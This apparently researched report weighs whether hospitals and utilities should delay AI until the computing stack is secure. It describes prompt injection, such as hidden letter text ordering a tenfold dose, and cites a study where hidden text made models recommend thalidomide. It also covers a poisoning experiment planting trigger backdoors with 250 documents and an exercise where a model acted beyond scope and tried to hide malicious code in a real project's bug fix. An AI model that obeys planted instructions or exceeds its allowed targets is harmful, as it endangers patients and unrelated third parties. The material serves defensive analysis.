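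Anthropic is working on a way to detect swapped or altered answers. Its prototype checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights, and the company now signs all the model text that moves through its internal systems. The signatures have revealed one rare, harmless glitch. These checks would protect an answer inside Anthropic's systems, but the hospital's own records software could still alter it after it arrived.

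### Libraries, model files and contractors

Smith and Ingram describe how, in late 2022, an attacker published a counterfeit PyTorch component in the main public library of Python software. It had the same name, torchtriton, as the genuine component in PyTorch's own collection. The standard installation tool gave priority to the public library, so developers who followed the normal steps installed the counterfeit. It collected usernames, network addresses and files from their home directories and sent them to the attacker.

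Model files can carry malicious code too. Pickle, a common format for them, can run code as soon as someone opens the file. In early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and others were still turning up a year later. Newer tools block embedded code unless the user allows it, and Smith and Ingram advise testing every downloaded model on an isolated machine first. But old formats are still in use. The library Keras added a safe mode for loading models, but to stay compatible it also accepted files from earlier versions. It loaded these in the old, unsafe way, so an attacker could bypass the safe mode by labeling a malicious file as old.

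Companies often compress a model by storing its weights with less precision. The studies that Smith and Ingram review found that someone can prepare a model so that compression triggers bad behaviour. A regulator who tested the full-size model would miss this behaviour in the compressed version that a hospital runs.

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated attacks through software suppliers as feasible for all five levels of attacker, including amateurs. They considered tampering with hardware in the supply chain much harder for the two weakest groups, because it takes physical access or a foothold in manufacturing. These ratings are expert opinions about the theft of research secrets, but the torchtriton attacker would have needed the same skills to sabotage a medical product.

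AI systems have begun to attempt such attacks themselves. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models. The institute had removed the models' normal safeguards and given them internet access. In ten runs the models acted against real targets outside the exercise, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix. The model had picked the wrong project, which shows that such attacks can also harm people with no connection to the intended target.

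Suppliers' workers can also gain access they should not have. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that contractors at firms that label its training data had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. The key let them use models outside their assigned work, including the then-restricted Mythos Preview for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it and that nobody took weights or customer data. Anthropic's own monitoring had not flagged the access before the tip.

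Anthropic has seen intruders use a customer's stolen account or key to attack that customer's own systems, and it caught several of them only by comparing many requests over time. It therefore plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days. Hospitals often insist that a provider store nothing, to protect patients' privacy, which would make it much harder for the provider to notice an intruder.

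### More flaws, found faster than people fix them

AI has made it much easier to find mistakes in software. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities were publicly recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year. Microsoft attributes the volume to language models.

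This is good news in one respect, because the flaws were already there and Microsoft has now removed them. Maintainers of other software have fixed far fewer. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that a critical review by VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. By that count, about 4% had been fixed. The true share could be higher, since some reports were probably recent and a maintainer may repair a flaw before anyone updates the ledger. But many open-source packages depend on a few volunteers, and AI can send them reports faster than they can read them.

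A published fix also has to be installed. Gekker and colleagues list distribution, integration, staff capacity and cost among the reasons organisations don't adopt existing security measures. A hospital can't restart every server on the day a patch arrives, and after an update it may need to check that its clinical software still works. Attackers have less to check, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the time from the discovery of a flaw to a confirmed working attack at 10 hours, down from 9.7 months in 2022.

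AI can now also combine flaws into a full intrusion. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that the institute had hardened, with no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, and both did original security research in the process. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken in. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in April.

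The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. A real hospital or power company would have some monitoring, and an alert defender might have interrupted the attack. But many real networks are less well hardened than this one.

The most important number may be the median price of a GPT-6.2 Astra run, $168. On RAND's scale, an attacker with $1,000 is an amateur, on the assumption that skill costs money. That sum would now pay for five runs. Ordinary customers can't buy the model without its safeguards, but someone who stole the weights could run it without safeguards or monitoring, so the theft of weights matters to hospitals.

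### Whether attackers use the flaws

VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of known flaws, a share that has stayed roughly the same as the total has grown. This suggests that if a hospital postponed a useful AI tool until its suppliers had fixed every known flaw, most of the repairs it waited for would not make anyone safer.

That is a good argument for fixing the dangerous flaws first, but the low percentage is less reassuring than it looks. When the total doubles and the share stays steady, the number of exploited flaws doubles too, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to roughly 1,400 in 2026. The percentage also applies to each flaw separately, while a hospital has to protect a whole system that may contain many. Suppose its software contains 50 of the year's new flaws, each with an independent 1.4% chance of being exploited. The chance that attackers somewhere exploit at least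 one of them is 1 − 0.986^50, or about 51%. This doesn't mean that anyone will attack this particular hospital, and real flaws are not independent, but a hospital's systems may well contain more than 50.

The count also includes only exploitation that someone has noticed. RAND reports that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them, and many of its national security experts said the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. The 1.4% is therefore least reliable for attackers at SL4 and SL5, who have the most reason to target a power grid or a defence ministry.

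Criminals mostly use easier methods. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) finds that the AI-driven hacking campaigns observed so far relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and services left open to the internet. A default password is usually a setup failure rather than a new software flaw, so much of this activity falls outside the 1.4%. Within weeks and at little cost, a hospital can change its passwords, close unused connections and patch the flaws that attackers are known to use, long before anyone sells a chip that withstands a device like the one in *TEE.fail*.

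## Weaknesses in the model: injected instructions and poisoned data

A hospital could change every default password, install every patch and rent only servers that pass attestation, and an attacker could still manipulate its AI. Suppose a patient writes to ask for more blood-pressure tablets, and the letter contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, for the AI assistant to order ten times the dose. If the model follows the instruction, the pharmacy receives a dangerous order. No check on the machines would detect anything wrong, because the chip calculates correctly, the weights match their digital signature, and the serving software returns exactly what the model produced.

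In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them. In a related attack, data poisoning, an attacker tampers with training or reference data so that a model behaves wrongly. For either attack, the attacker only has to write something that the model will read during training or use, and does not need to break into the computers that run it.

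Much of the AI in hospitals is vulnerable to data poisoning but not to prompt injection. These predictive tools take in numbers, such as a patient's age, pulse and blood test results, and return a risk score. Someone could poison the records they were trained on, but nobody can inject instructions because the tools do not follow any. Prompt injection threatens the newer tools built on language models, which read letters, notes and web pages and sometimes act on them.

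### No fixed boundary between instructions and data

Specialists often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research. The article calls the comparison dangerous because prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may have no fix.

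A parameterised query prevents SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the gap. Whatever the text contains, the database can only treat it as a value, such as a name to look up. This works even against attacks nobody has thought of yet, because the database handles commands and values differently.

A language model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and repeatedly calculates which token is likely to come next. David C gives the example of a recruiter's AI that scores applicants' CVs. An applicant may get an interview by hiding a line in their CV that tells the AI to approve it, because the model processes that line in the same way as the recruiter's criteria.

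Developers have tried to add a boundary between instructions and data by training models to prioritize the operator's instructions, marking outside text as data, and running detectors that look for planted commands. Microsoft found that marking outside text makes injection harder. David C is wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways. He thinks it "very possible" that prompt injection will never be fully mitigated, and he advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop it.

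His argument doesn't show how often attacks will succeed. If a model only predicts the next token, nothing in its design guarantees that it will ignore a planted command, but training might still make obedience very rare. Human clerks also receive orders and information in the same language, and most don't obey a command in a stranger's letter. But an engineer can rule out SQL injection with a parameterised query. With a language model, she can only estimate how often an injection will work, and attackers can study the defence before choosing their words.

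David C prefers to describe the model as a confused deputy, a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority for them. A patient can't write a prescription, for example, but an assistant that reads the patient's letter may be able to. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable". Designers should therefore assume that an attacker can do anything the model's tools can do, and limit the tools accordingly. He writes that if the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model.

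He also worries about timing. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, because databases had become a core part of many websites before their owners protected them. The attacks became rare only after years of breaches. Organisations are now building generative AI into most of their applications, and there may never be a comparable fix for injected instructions.

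An attacker can inject a command directly, by typing it, or indirectly, by placing it in text or files the model will read. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a paper on health systems, gives the example of a user who tells a poorly secured assistant to ignore its instructions and list every patient with HIV. The hospital can prevent that leak by letting the assistant open only the records the user is allowed to see. This limit is less effective against a command hidden in a letter, because the doctor who opens the letter is honest and has the right to see the records and prescribe drugs. Staff may not see the command. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) lists invisible characters, file metadata and images among the possible hiding places.

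### Tests on models that give medical advice

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025) tested whether injected text could make commercial models recommend dangerous treatments. The study used 12 scenarios, each a six-turn conversation between a patient and a model. In half of the conversations, the researchers' software added hidden text to the patient's third message, just before the model recommended a treatment. Some of this text nudged the model towards a product, such as red ginseng for diabetes or the opioid oxycodone for a cough. For the drugs that models were most likely to refuse to recommend, the hidden text cited invented research reviews or guidelines.

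The team ran each scenario three times on each of three lightweight models, with and without the attack, for 216 conversations in total. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 without the attack. In 75 of the attacked conversations, the bad advice persisted two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave the unsafe recommendation in every attacked conversation, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36.

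Some of this advice was much less dangerous than the rest, and 45 of the 102 successes were recommendations of ginseng. For the scenarios with the greatest potential harm, the paper reports a success rate of 91.7%, or 33 of 36. But it lists five such scenarios, each attacked nine times, for a total of 45 attempts. The paper appears to have swapped the figures for its top two harm levels. If so, the correct rate is 93.3%, or 42 of 45.

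In October 2025 the team tried one of the worst scenarios on three leading models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. This time the software imitated malicious code in a patient's web browser and added hidden instructions to the first message. In 14 of 15 runs, the model recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. No model did so in the runs without the attack. The attack failed once, when Claude started to use the planted text and then corrected itself.

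These rates are rough because each model was run only five times. An attack that works on a model 55% of the time would still succeed in all five runs in about one experiment in 20. The companies have since released newer models, which may be more resistant.

The set-up also favoured the attacker. The planted text arrived inside the patient's own message, which a model is supposed to act on, so training it to distrust outside documents might not have helped. An attacker whose code can change what a patient sends from a browser could probably also change the answer on the screen, without fooling the model. A hospital therefore can't use the results to estimate how often a command hidden in a letter would succeed. No clinician reviewed the answers either. Most doctors would refuse to prescribe thalidomide in pregnancy, but fewer might notice a slightly wrong dose.

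The invented guidelines exposed a problem that solving prompt injection would not fix. A forged guideline contains no command, so a model that ignored every planted instruction would still have to distinguish it from a genuine one. Lee and colleagues conclude that language models can't do this reliably when the forgery is properly formatted. If an attacker slipped a false dosing table into the library that a hospital's assistant consults, the assistant could harm patients even while following its legitimate instructions perfectly.

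### What a 1% success rate means

A model that resisted 99% of injections would do far better than any model in that study, but whether that would be good enough depends on how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a 1% success rate, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts and a 99.3% chance in 500.

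| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

To keep the chance below 1% over 500 attempts, the model could fail no more than about once in 50,000.

Independence means that the result of one attempt doesn't affect the chances of the next, but in practice it often does. If a model always rejects a certain letter, sending it 500 times gains nothing, and the formula exaggerates the danger. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the formula predicts. He could also buy access to the same model and practise until he has a letter that works, and then the hospital would see only one attempt.

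The hospital can also reduce the attacker's chances by monitoring for failed attempts. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack, so failed attempts to use a tool may reveal the attack early. Suppose each failed attempt has a 10% chance of raising an alarm, after which the hospital blocks the attacker for good. With a 1% success rate per attempt, the attacker then has only about a 9% chance of ever succeeding, however many attempts he planned. Making the model ten times as resistant, without any monitoring, leaves a 39% chance over 500 attempts. Monitoring helps much less if the attacker sends one letter to each of 500 hospitals, because each hospital sees only one attempt. About five of the letters would succeed.

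A developer's claim that its model resists 99% of injections is therefore hard to interpret unless the buyer also knows how many attempts the testers made against each target and whether they adapted their attacks to the model's defences.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning can happen before a hospital has chosen a product. Developers train language models on vast amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. The volume of training data used to look like a protection because previous studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of it, such as 0.1%, which is an unrealistic amount of text for a large model.

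Souly and colleagues, a team led by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data, each containing ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They aimed to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, so that the model would produce gibberish after the phrase and write normally otherwise.

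One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked on models of every size tested, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. If an attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of that data, they would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Companies next fine-tune a model on a smaller set of examples, some of which may come from outside contractors. The team poisoned this stage too, training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Without the trigger, the model behaved normally and did about as well on standard tests as an unpoisoned model, so a buyer testing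 it would probably miss the backdoor.

But a backdoor that changed certain patients' doses might need more documents than one that produces gibberish, and the study did not test anything so complex. It also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the safety training that companies do before release. Souly and colleagues call the earlier evidence on this inconclusive. In one of their smaller experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Their largest models were also small compared with today's leading ones.

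The attacker also has to get the trigger into the model's input. A rare phrase is unlikely to come up in testing, but someone has to insert it later, perhaps in a letter. A common phrase, such as the name of a drug, will appear without anyone inserting it, but it may also appear in the hospital's own tests and reveal the fault.

Attackers can also make a model state false facts without a trigger. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study in Nature Medicine, by Alber, Yang and colleagues, as evidence that poisoned training data can affect medical language models. Changing the weights directly can have a similar effect. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) planted false medical facts by altering 1.1% of a model's weights, and the model kept its performance on other medical tasks. A signature check would reveal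 such a change if it was made after the model's release, but it would not detect poisoned training data.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026 attackers used Binance's own AI tool to steal about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange. An exchange is not a critical mission like a hospital or a power grid, but any organisation that gives an AI tool access to its internal systems faces a similar danger.

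*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's incident report on the attack, which began in June. An engineer who worked on the wallets that hold Binance's cryptocurrency downloaded a compromised programming tool he had found through a search engine. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. They put him through several rounds of interviews for a company that did not exist, then asked him to download a coding test that contained malicious software.

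On 20 October the attackers used the compromised computer and Binance's internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers. They drained five wallets of one currency within four minutes, then moved on to others. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that they were still taking money nearly four hours after the first theft, while Binance tried to lock down its systems. The FBI blames North Korea, which denies responsibility.

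Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI was the only new element. The other steps included a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," he said. Segal sells a product that detects suspicious activity on video calls, so he has an interest in how companies understand the attack, but the published sequence of events supports him. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026), published the day before Binance released its findings, reports that other experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and manipulate people. Both views can be correct, since attackers may use AI for work they could do without it.

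Constantin does not mention prompt injection or data poisoning in describing the incident report. The attackers may simply have given the tool commands from the engineer's computer. If so, even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not have stopped them, because the commands came from an account that was entitled to give them. It is also unclear whether the attackers could have reached the two developers without the tool. The theft is therefore weak evidence about prompt injection, but better evidence that an intruder who takes over an employee's computer can also gain the use of the company's AI. Binance took the conventional steps of rebuilding systems and withdrawing credentials linked to the affected engineers (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*).

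### Which weaknesses have a fix

Some of these weaknesses have ordinary remedies. A hospital can control who edits the guidelines its assistant consults, and check those guidelines against the publishers' copies. It can check the signature on a model's weights each time it loads them. It can ban unapproved browser extensions on staff computers, which would block one route for the attack that Lee and colleagues simulated. It can't do this for patients at home.

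Poisoned training data is harder to deal with. A developer can filter its sources, record where each document came from and train further on clean text, all of which should lower the risk. But in the experiment with the largest models, the poison was 250 documents among the equivalent of about 155 million. A developer that finds no poison can't be sure the data is clean, and a hospital that rents the finished model usually can't inspect the training data.

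Prompt injection can be contained but not eliminated, at least while language models work as they do now. A hospital can make attacks less likely to succeed, watch for failed attempts and restrict what the model can do when one gets through. Better-protected data centres have a draft standard and a target of 2028 or 2029, but there is no comparable date for a language model that is immune to injection. A rule that hospitals must wait for such a model would indefinitely prevent them from using language models to read patients' letters, but it would not affect a tool that calculates a risk score from blood tests.

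## The argument for waiting and the objections to each premise

A hospital that waited for a language model immune to injection might wait forever, so the case for delay has to be about how much risk to accept in the meantime. It comes down to five premises:

1. Failure in a critical mission does grave harm.
2. Attackers can turn weaknesses in the stack into that harm.
3. Nobody can yet bound the risk well enough to accept it.
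4. Delay costs less than the risk.
5. Protection added later costs far more, or is impossible.

If all five premises are true, an organisation should secure the stack before it uses AI in a critical mission. The last premise is meant to rule out the compromise of starting now and adding the security later.

Few people defend the whole list, though Lee, the head of the industrial security company Dragos, comes fairly close. He wants companies to be able to see what is happening on their industrial networks before they speed up their use of AI, but he does not ask them to wait for secure chips or models. Others agree that the danger is real but oppose waiting.

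### How grave the harm would be

The first premise is nearly true by definition, since a mission counts as critical only if failure can do such harm. Pendleton and colleagues contrast a bank, where a failed AI model may send a customer a needless fraud alert, with a utility, where a failed AI-enabled control system may cut off power or water. Researchers have also linked ransomware attacks on hospitals to patients' deaths.

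One objection is that the failure of an AI tool may not cause serious harm. If a ward's AI warning tool stops working, nurses go back to checking patients the way they did before they had it, and most likely nobody dies. This is a good objection for many of the advisory tools that hospitals use today. It is weaker when an attacker has altered the tool and left it running, because nobody knows to go back to the old way.

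The reply also depends on having people who remember how to do the work without AI. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace human labour gradually, which would leave fewer opportunities to step in or reverse course. A water company that lets its night operators go once an AI runs the pumps can't immediately call them back when the AI fails. The same failure can therefore become more harmful over the years even if nobody changes the software. In May, CISA (2026) described AI agents as increasingly integrated into mission-critical environments.

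### Whether attackers can cause it

Some attackers want to disrupt physical services and are learning how. Lee reports that the group Kamacite spent months mapping control loops across American infrastructure. Another group, Electrum, attacked the Ukrainian grid in 2015 and 2016. In December 2025 it struck Poland, in what he calls the first major coordinated cyberattack on distributed energy resources, which are small, scattered equipment such as wind and solar farms. The targets included renewable energy management systems, which companies are now using AI to optimise. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, adds that attackers already use AI to find flaws and target industrial controllers. The group drew on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants.

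None of this shows that AI inside the target gives attackers a new way to do harm. Lee describes no AI in the equipment that Electrum attacked. A group that can already trip a substation has little reason to learn how to poison a model. If attackers always prefer the easier route, a utility that refuses AI remains about as exposed as before.

The broadest evidence on the other side is a survey of expert opinion, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm 24 kinds of AI risk would do over the next five years. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels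 of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of infrastructure across a continent.

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. Their average estimate for cyberattacks and weapons was 21%, or 12% if organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. Even with those efforts, none of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

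The 21% is easy to misuse in this debate because it covers people who use AI as a weapon, including to design biological weapons, and a hospital that refused all AI would still face them. The relevant category is security vulnerabilities in AI systems, their development tools and their hardware, in which 103 of the participants claimed expertise. One participant expected "substantial" incidents of this kind to be frequent. A substantial incident on the study's scale can mean up to 99 casualties or $100 million in losses. The same participant thought a catastrophe was unlikely but plausible, either through industrial control systems or through a widely used component that attackers had compromised. The participant expected better isolation, signed software and rehearsed responses to make the worst outcomes rarer, but expected substantial incidents to stay common because more organisations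 would be using AI.

These estimates are opinions, and they may well be too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues cite research in which such specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did. On the other hand, the participants answered before AI models had broken into any of the UK AI Security Institute's test networks.

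A hospital also can't use these numbers to estimate the chance of an attack on its own dosing tool, because they cover the whole world. A 5% chance over five years is about 1% a year worldwide. The experts judged information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors across all the risks, but the survey grouped utilities with shops and transport, so it offers little on power grids. The survey is good evidence that specialists take harm through insecure AI seriously, but its estimates are a poor guide to how often that harm will happen.

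### Whether anyone can bound the risk

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) comes close to stating the third premise. Six agencies from five countries wrote it, including America's National Security Agency and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In a passage quoted in ASIS International's *Agentic AI Safety Guidance*, it advises that until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and put resilience, reversibility and risk containment before efficiency gains.

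Sledjeski's *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* gives three reasons why the risk to infrastructure is hard to assess: the pace of AI development, its scale, and the ways systems depend on one another. American operators can't rely on certification either because, as OpenMined points out, they have no AI-specific minimum requirements for safety or security.

But an organisation can limit the damage from an attack without knowing how likely the attack is. If a mechanical stop prevents a pump from delivering more than a safe dose, the hospital doesn't need to know how often someone will take over the software. The six agencies rely on this kind of reasoning. They warn that agents are unpredictable but are willing to see organisations use them, and they advise introducing them step by step, beginning with clearly defined low-risk tasks, and continuing to reassess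 them.

That defeats the premise as a general claim about AI, though the premise still holds for some uses. A limit helps only if an attacker who compromises the rest of the system can't also remove the limit, and some uses have no obvious limit. For example, a tool that advises a government on whether a missile launch is real can do damage with one wrong sentence. Testing seldom makes up for the lack of an effective limit, because testers can't try everything a future attacker might.

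Limiting the harm at one site also does not limit the number of sites affected. If a hospital ensures that a compromised tool could kill no more than five people, its managers might reasonably accept that risk. If a thousand hospitals made the same decision about the same tool, they would together have accepted a risk of up to 5,000 deaths, without anyone having considered the total.

### What delay costs

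Waiting also harms people, though nobody can identify them. In a Swedish trial, radiologists who used AI found more breast cancers than those who did not, and a screening service that holds back such a tool will miss some tumours it could have caught. These missed cancers are easy to leave out of the decision because they don't lead to an inquiry, as an attack on a hospital does.

The objection that delay harms patients is strong only when someone has shown that the tool saves lives. Delaying a billing or scheduling tool by a year wastes money and staff time, and much of what utilities do with AI is similar. Anyone who raises the objection should be able to point to evidence that the tool would have helped those patients.

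A hospital that postpones AI keeps relying on what it has, which may be an unpatched computer or an exhausted doctor. An expert in the survey by Saeri and colleagues gave the example of a formula doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate kidney function in certain groups of patients, who are then less likely to receive a transplant, and some die waiting. The expert asked whether to count all those deaths as harm from the formula or only those beyond what the most likely alternative would cause. The same question applies to AI. If a tool makes a dangerous error in one case in 1,000 and the staff it assists make one in 200, delaying the tool keeps the higher error rate in place.

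The comparison is fair only if the AI replaces the old system, and often it is added to that system instead. Lee writes that industrial sites already have so little monitoring that, after an incident, many can't determine what happened, and that AI adds layers of automated decisions to the same sites. Such a utility keeps its old weaknesses and gains new ones. The poor state of existing systems is therefore a much stronger argument for AI that lets an organisation switch off a worse system than for AI that adds a connection to one.

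One objection to waiting is that rivals will not wait. The US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, has made this argument most bluntly. In a January 2026 memo, its secretary, Pete Hegseth, called military AI "a race", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The department's strategy (Department of War, 2026) gives its leading projects six months to get a first version to users and requires monthly progress reports. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* quotes the memo's central judgement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means that an AI does what the people in charge of it intend.

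Hegseth has applied the same thinking to security reviews. In a speech covered in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treats barriers such as testing and the "authority to operate" as operational risks. An authority to operate is the formal approval a system needs before it runs on a government network, so he was in effect treating the demand for evidence as a risk. Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* recounts a calmer version from a debate, in which one team argued that falling behind technologically is the most dangerous risk and that an imperfect strategy today is better than a perfect one tomorrow.

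If a rival would gain a decisive advantage during the delay, waiting could do enormous harm, and the premise would fail for that use. But an army that depends on an AI its enemy can manipulate has not gained that advantage, since the enemy can take it away in battle. Inkstick's critic objects that the strategy measures success by the speed of adoption rather than by reliability or performance. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West go further, arguing that talk of an arms race has itself become a reason to weaken safety thresholds for military AI.

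Other parts of the same government still demand some evidence. Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* explains that another of the administration's memos makes assurance a contract term, requiring a supplier's AI to perform reliably, hold up beyond the conditions it was built for, and follow the commander's intent. Officials can demand robustness that nobody knows how to deliver, but those who write such terms evidently don't think speed is enough. The argument for speed is also about military opponents, so it gives a hospital no reason to automate its prescriptions before a hospital in another country does.

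A ban on AI throughout a power company would deprive its defenders of tools that their attackers already have. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* argues that attackers are using AI to find and exploit flaws faster, and that this will probably erode traditional defences unless defenders advance too. It suggests that defenders use AI to decide which flaws to patch first, sort through alerts, and find combinations of flaws that look minor separately. In one of its illustrations, an AI links a harmless-looking misconfiguration, an account with too many permissions and a small software flaw into a single route through an organisation's network. The OT Cyber Coalition also wants the US government to support AI-enabled defences in industrial systems.

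The objection succeeds against a ban that broad, and a supporter of waiting can concede it. A rule can permit an AI that reads the company's source code on a separate machine while delaying one that opens circuit breakers. The security tools still need care. The Australian agency's hypothetical AI has "relatively broad permissions" and a map of the network's weak points, so anyone who took control of it would have both. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise expects AI to give infrastructure operators better tools for detecting attacks but also to create new cyber threats. The Australian agency cautions that finding vulnerabilities does not by itself improve security. Someone has to fix them, and human maintainers are already far behind.

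OpenMined describes AI security as "an ongoing process", and the Australian agency accepts that no strategy gives complete protection. If "wait until the stack is secure" means waiting until it has no exploitable flaws, the wait will never end. Anyone who argues for this delay without saying when it would end is arguing for a permanent ban, and should defend it as one.

A supporter of waiting can answer the objection by naming conditions that an organisation could satisfy within a known time, instead of waiting until attackers have no new methods. Lee, for example, demands monitoring. In data from his company, Dragos, industrial organisations with comprehensive visibility into their networks detected and contained ransomware in an average of five days, against 42 days for the industry as a whole. Dragos sells such monitoring, and companies that buy it may be better run in other ways, so the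 monitoring probably does not explain the whole difference. But a utility can install it in months and can tell when it has done so. Replacing default passwords and rehearsing manual operation are similar.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI tool prevents two deaths a month at one hospital. Each month there is a 0.5% chance that an attacker compromises it, and a successful attack kills 100 patients. The expected loss from attacks is 0.005 × 100, or 0.5 deaths a month. Each month that the hospital waited to use the tool would therefore lead to 1.5 more deaths on average.

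If 200 hospitals share one such tool, a single attack reaches all of them at once. An attack on one hospital would not affect the others if each used a separate tool with separate weaknesses.

| | One hospital | 200 hospitals, separate tools | 200 hospitals, one shared tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths averted each month | 2 | 400 | 400 |
| Expected deaths from attack each month | 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
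| Ratio of benefit to expected loss | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| Deaths from one successful attack | 100 | 100 | 20,000 |
| Chance of 600 or more attack deaths in a month | None | About 0.06% | 0.5% |

The ratio is the same in every column, so anyone who looks only at expected deaths will treat the three cases alike, but the losses are distributed differently. At a single hospital, the tool would take 50 months to save as many people as one attack would kill, and there is about a 22% chance of an attack within that time. Over the same period, 200 hospitals with separate tools would save 20,000 people and suffer about 50 attacks, which would kill around 5,000. The total is very unlikely to stray far from that because the risks average out across hospitals. With a shared tool, the whole country faces the same odds as the single hospital, with a 22% chance of losing 20,000 people before the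 tool has saved that many.

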